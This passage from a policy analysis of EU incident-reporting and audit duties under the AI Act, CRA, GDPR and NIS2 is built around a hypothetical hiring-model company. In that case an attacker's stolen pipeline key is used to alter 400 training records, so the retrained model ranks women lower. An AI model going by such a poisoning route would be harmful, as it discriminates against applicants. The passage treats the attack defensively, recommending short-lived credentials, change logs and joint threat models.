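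For the hosted version, the same attack on the same records leads to no CRA report, even though it affects applicants in the same way. This difference comes entirely from how employers receive the software, and applicants gain nothing from it.

Whether Article 73 of the AI Act requires the company to report the incident depends on what the attacker did to the model. Rankings that discriminate against women could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, which is one kind of serious incident. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* lists the other kinds as death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. Poor rankings wouldn't usually qualify as any of these. If the attacker had changed 400 records at random, the break-in would have been just as serious,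 but the company might not have had to report it under Article 73.

The law firm Jones Walker (2025) puts the deadline at two to fifteen days. The usual limit is fifteen days, but it is two for a "widespread infringement", which the draft guidance describes as one that harms people in several member states. The company has customers in several countries, so it should plan for two days and report by 15 March.

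Employers, as deployers, must also tell the provider immediately if they identify a serious incident, and the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The hospital's recruiter noticed the problem first, but probably thought it was bad software rather than an incident. The company's instructions should explain that sudden changes in one group's rankings are worth reporting.

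The draft guidance also warns providers that, before informing the authorities, they should not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation. A model team should therefore save the poisoned model, the data and the logs before it deletes the false records and retrains, which it would normally want to do at once. Once it has saved them, it can put employers back on the February version while it informs the authority.

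Under the draft guidance, companies that already report under laws such as NIS2 or DORA have to report under Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. This changes very little for hiring software, since such a breach is the most likely reason for a report anyway. When the European Commission published the draft in September 2025, it asked for examples of how the reporting regimes interact (*AI Act*, 2025), and a case like this one would have been useful.

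Under the GDPR, unlawfully altering personal data is a breach even if nobody copies it. Who reports it depends on who decides why and how the data is used. The employers normally decide this for their own hiring records, and the résumé company processes the records on their behalf. The company would therefore have to tell up to 60 employers, each of which would then have to consider notifying its data-protection authority. If the company decides for itself to use the records to improve its product, it is probably responsible for that use and has its own 72-hour deadline to report. Applicants must also be told if the risk to them is high, and losing the chance of a job may well count as a high risk.

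The deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of a breach or incident. The résumé company could argue that it wasn't aware until 13 March, when it put the two halves together. An authority might reply that the login alert on 1 March should have led to a proper check of the records. Having separate teams isn't a good excuse for the delay.

### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports, run by ENISA. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the idea as "report once, share many". Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws the portal would cover as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the CRA and the EU's laws on critical entities and electronic identity. The list doesn't include the AI Act, so the résumé company would still need to file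 a separate report under Article 73 of that act.

For NIS2, the proposed portal would change only where organisations send their reports, and the existing triggers, contents and deadlines would stay the same, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The Commission also proposed a lighter rule for data breaches, under which organisations would report only high-risk breaches and have 96 hours to do so.

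Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported that several governments found the portal too complex and worried about risks to national security. A single database of every unfixed weakness in Europe would interest foreign intelligence services. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint paper on the portal, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026).

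On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want each country to have a national entry point, with an EU-level information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Their position also includes steps towards a common framework for notifications and cross-border incidents, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it hadn't done by late October. The résumé company should therefore plan for separate reports.

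Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification* reports that McGrath, the European commissioner for justice, criticised member states for abandoning the single portal. CENTR, an association of European internet domain registries, disagrees, arguing that an EU portal would help only a limited number of companies because one member state usually oversees each company's reports.

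CENTR's point is fair for the résumé company's own reports, but the company's customers are in several countries and would report to different authorities about the same 400 records. National entry points would help most if they all used the same form.

A narrower portal, ENISA's reporting platform for the CRA, has been running since September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). The company can use it for the installed version, but not to report a data breach or a discriminatory ranking.

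### Duplicate evidence and divided audits

Some requirements the résumé company must meet have no standard that would help it prove compliance, while for others several people ask it for the same proof.

Pipeline credentials are an example of the first. The company can follow ISO/IEC 27001 or ETSI's baseline instead and put the results in its AI Act file, though an authority might want something else. In a recital to the July 2026 amendment, lawmakers attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The recital gives no figure, and it concerns the Act as a whole rather than cybersecurity.

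The reporting duties overlap. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes existing regimes that require "similar but not identical" information on different schedules and forms. The résumé company would describe the stolen key in its CRA notification, its Article 73 report and its messages to employers. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* says financial firms have warned that a shared portal alone won't necessarily simplify reporting. These complaints come from law firms and companies with an interest in lighter rules, but the table of deadlines above supports their basic point.

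The company can reduce the work by keeping one set of evidence and labelling each item with the requirements it supports. A record of who can access the training data would serve the AI Act, the GDPR, the hospital's supplier review and the bank's contract. An existing certificate can cover the shared items, and the company can add AI test results separately. Lawmakers have accepted this approach for assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights. Since July 2026, deployers that must carry out such an assessment can refer to or copy relevant parts of their data-protection assessment.

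If one auditor accepts a certificate without checking its scope and three others reuse that auditor's evidence, all four files will contain the same mistake. The résumé company should record what each document doesn't cover, and in particular whether it covers the training cluster.

Finding someone to check the whole system is harder. The AI Act doesn't require an outside auditor for hiring software. If the company hires one anyway, a security auditor may accept the cancelled key as proof that the company handled the incident, while an AI specialist may test the released model without asking who could change its data.

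For systems that need an outside assessor, the July 2026 amendment adds a list of codes showing what each assessment body may assess. The codes cover product categories and types of AI, such as systems that process text or structured data. They should prevent a body with expertise only in lifts from assessing a language model, but they are less helpful in showing whether someone who understands text models can also assess cloud accounts.

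A security auditor and a data scientist could review the system together, so one person wouldn't need both skills. They would need to work from the same threat model, meaning an account of how an attack might happen. For the résumé company, this could be a single page that follows the stolen key through the login, the changed records, the retraining, the release and the altered ranking. Beside each step, the company would name the person responsible and the evidence that would reveal the attack.

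The same page would improve the résumé company's tests. A penetration tester often stops after getting into the data store, because that counts as success, while a model tester often starts with a file of false records and doesn't ask how they got there. Cloud companies also restrict what customers may test on shared machines. The résumé company could avoid these problems by giving a tester a real pipeline key for a copy of the system, asking the tester to make one particular change in the rankings, and seeing which team notices first. That wouldn't test the cloud company's defences, for which the certificate is still the best evidence a small customer can get.

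### The burden on a small company

A company of thirty people can't easily staff separate teams for security, AI testing, contracts and incident reports. In the March incident, it might send an early warning, a full notification and a final report under the CRA, another report under the AI Act, and notices to 60 employers. Most of the urgent work would fall within three days, while the same few engineers were trying to repair the model.

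The July 2026 amendment lets small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which outside assessors have to accept. It also lets start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way, if they have no partner or linked companies. Under the CRA, small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to send the report.

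DLA Piper warns that simplified documentation "is not light documentation". The concessions help the résumé company more with paperwork than with engineering, because it still has to reach the same level of security and the form doesn't include instructions for detecting 400 false records.

Schnurr warns that suppliers could receive so many broad or speculative requests under Article 25(4) that their answers to the important ones would be delayed. A model supplier with thousands of small customers can't meet with each of them. Publishing one good security document for each version of the model would answer most questions with less work, and would help small customers that have no bargaining power. Schnurr's argument relies on illustrative supply chains rather than a survey of companies, so it identifies where these burdens could arise but doesn't measure them.

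The company can keep costs down by paying first for measures that help it comply with several laws at once. Replacing the long-lived key with short-lived credentials would have made this attack much harder. A log of changes to the training records would have exposed it early and supplied most of the facts for every report. Neither measure needs an AI specialist. The company would still have to pay for tests of how false records affect its rankings, because none of its suppliers can run them.
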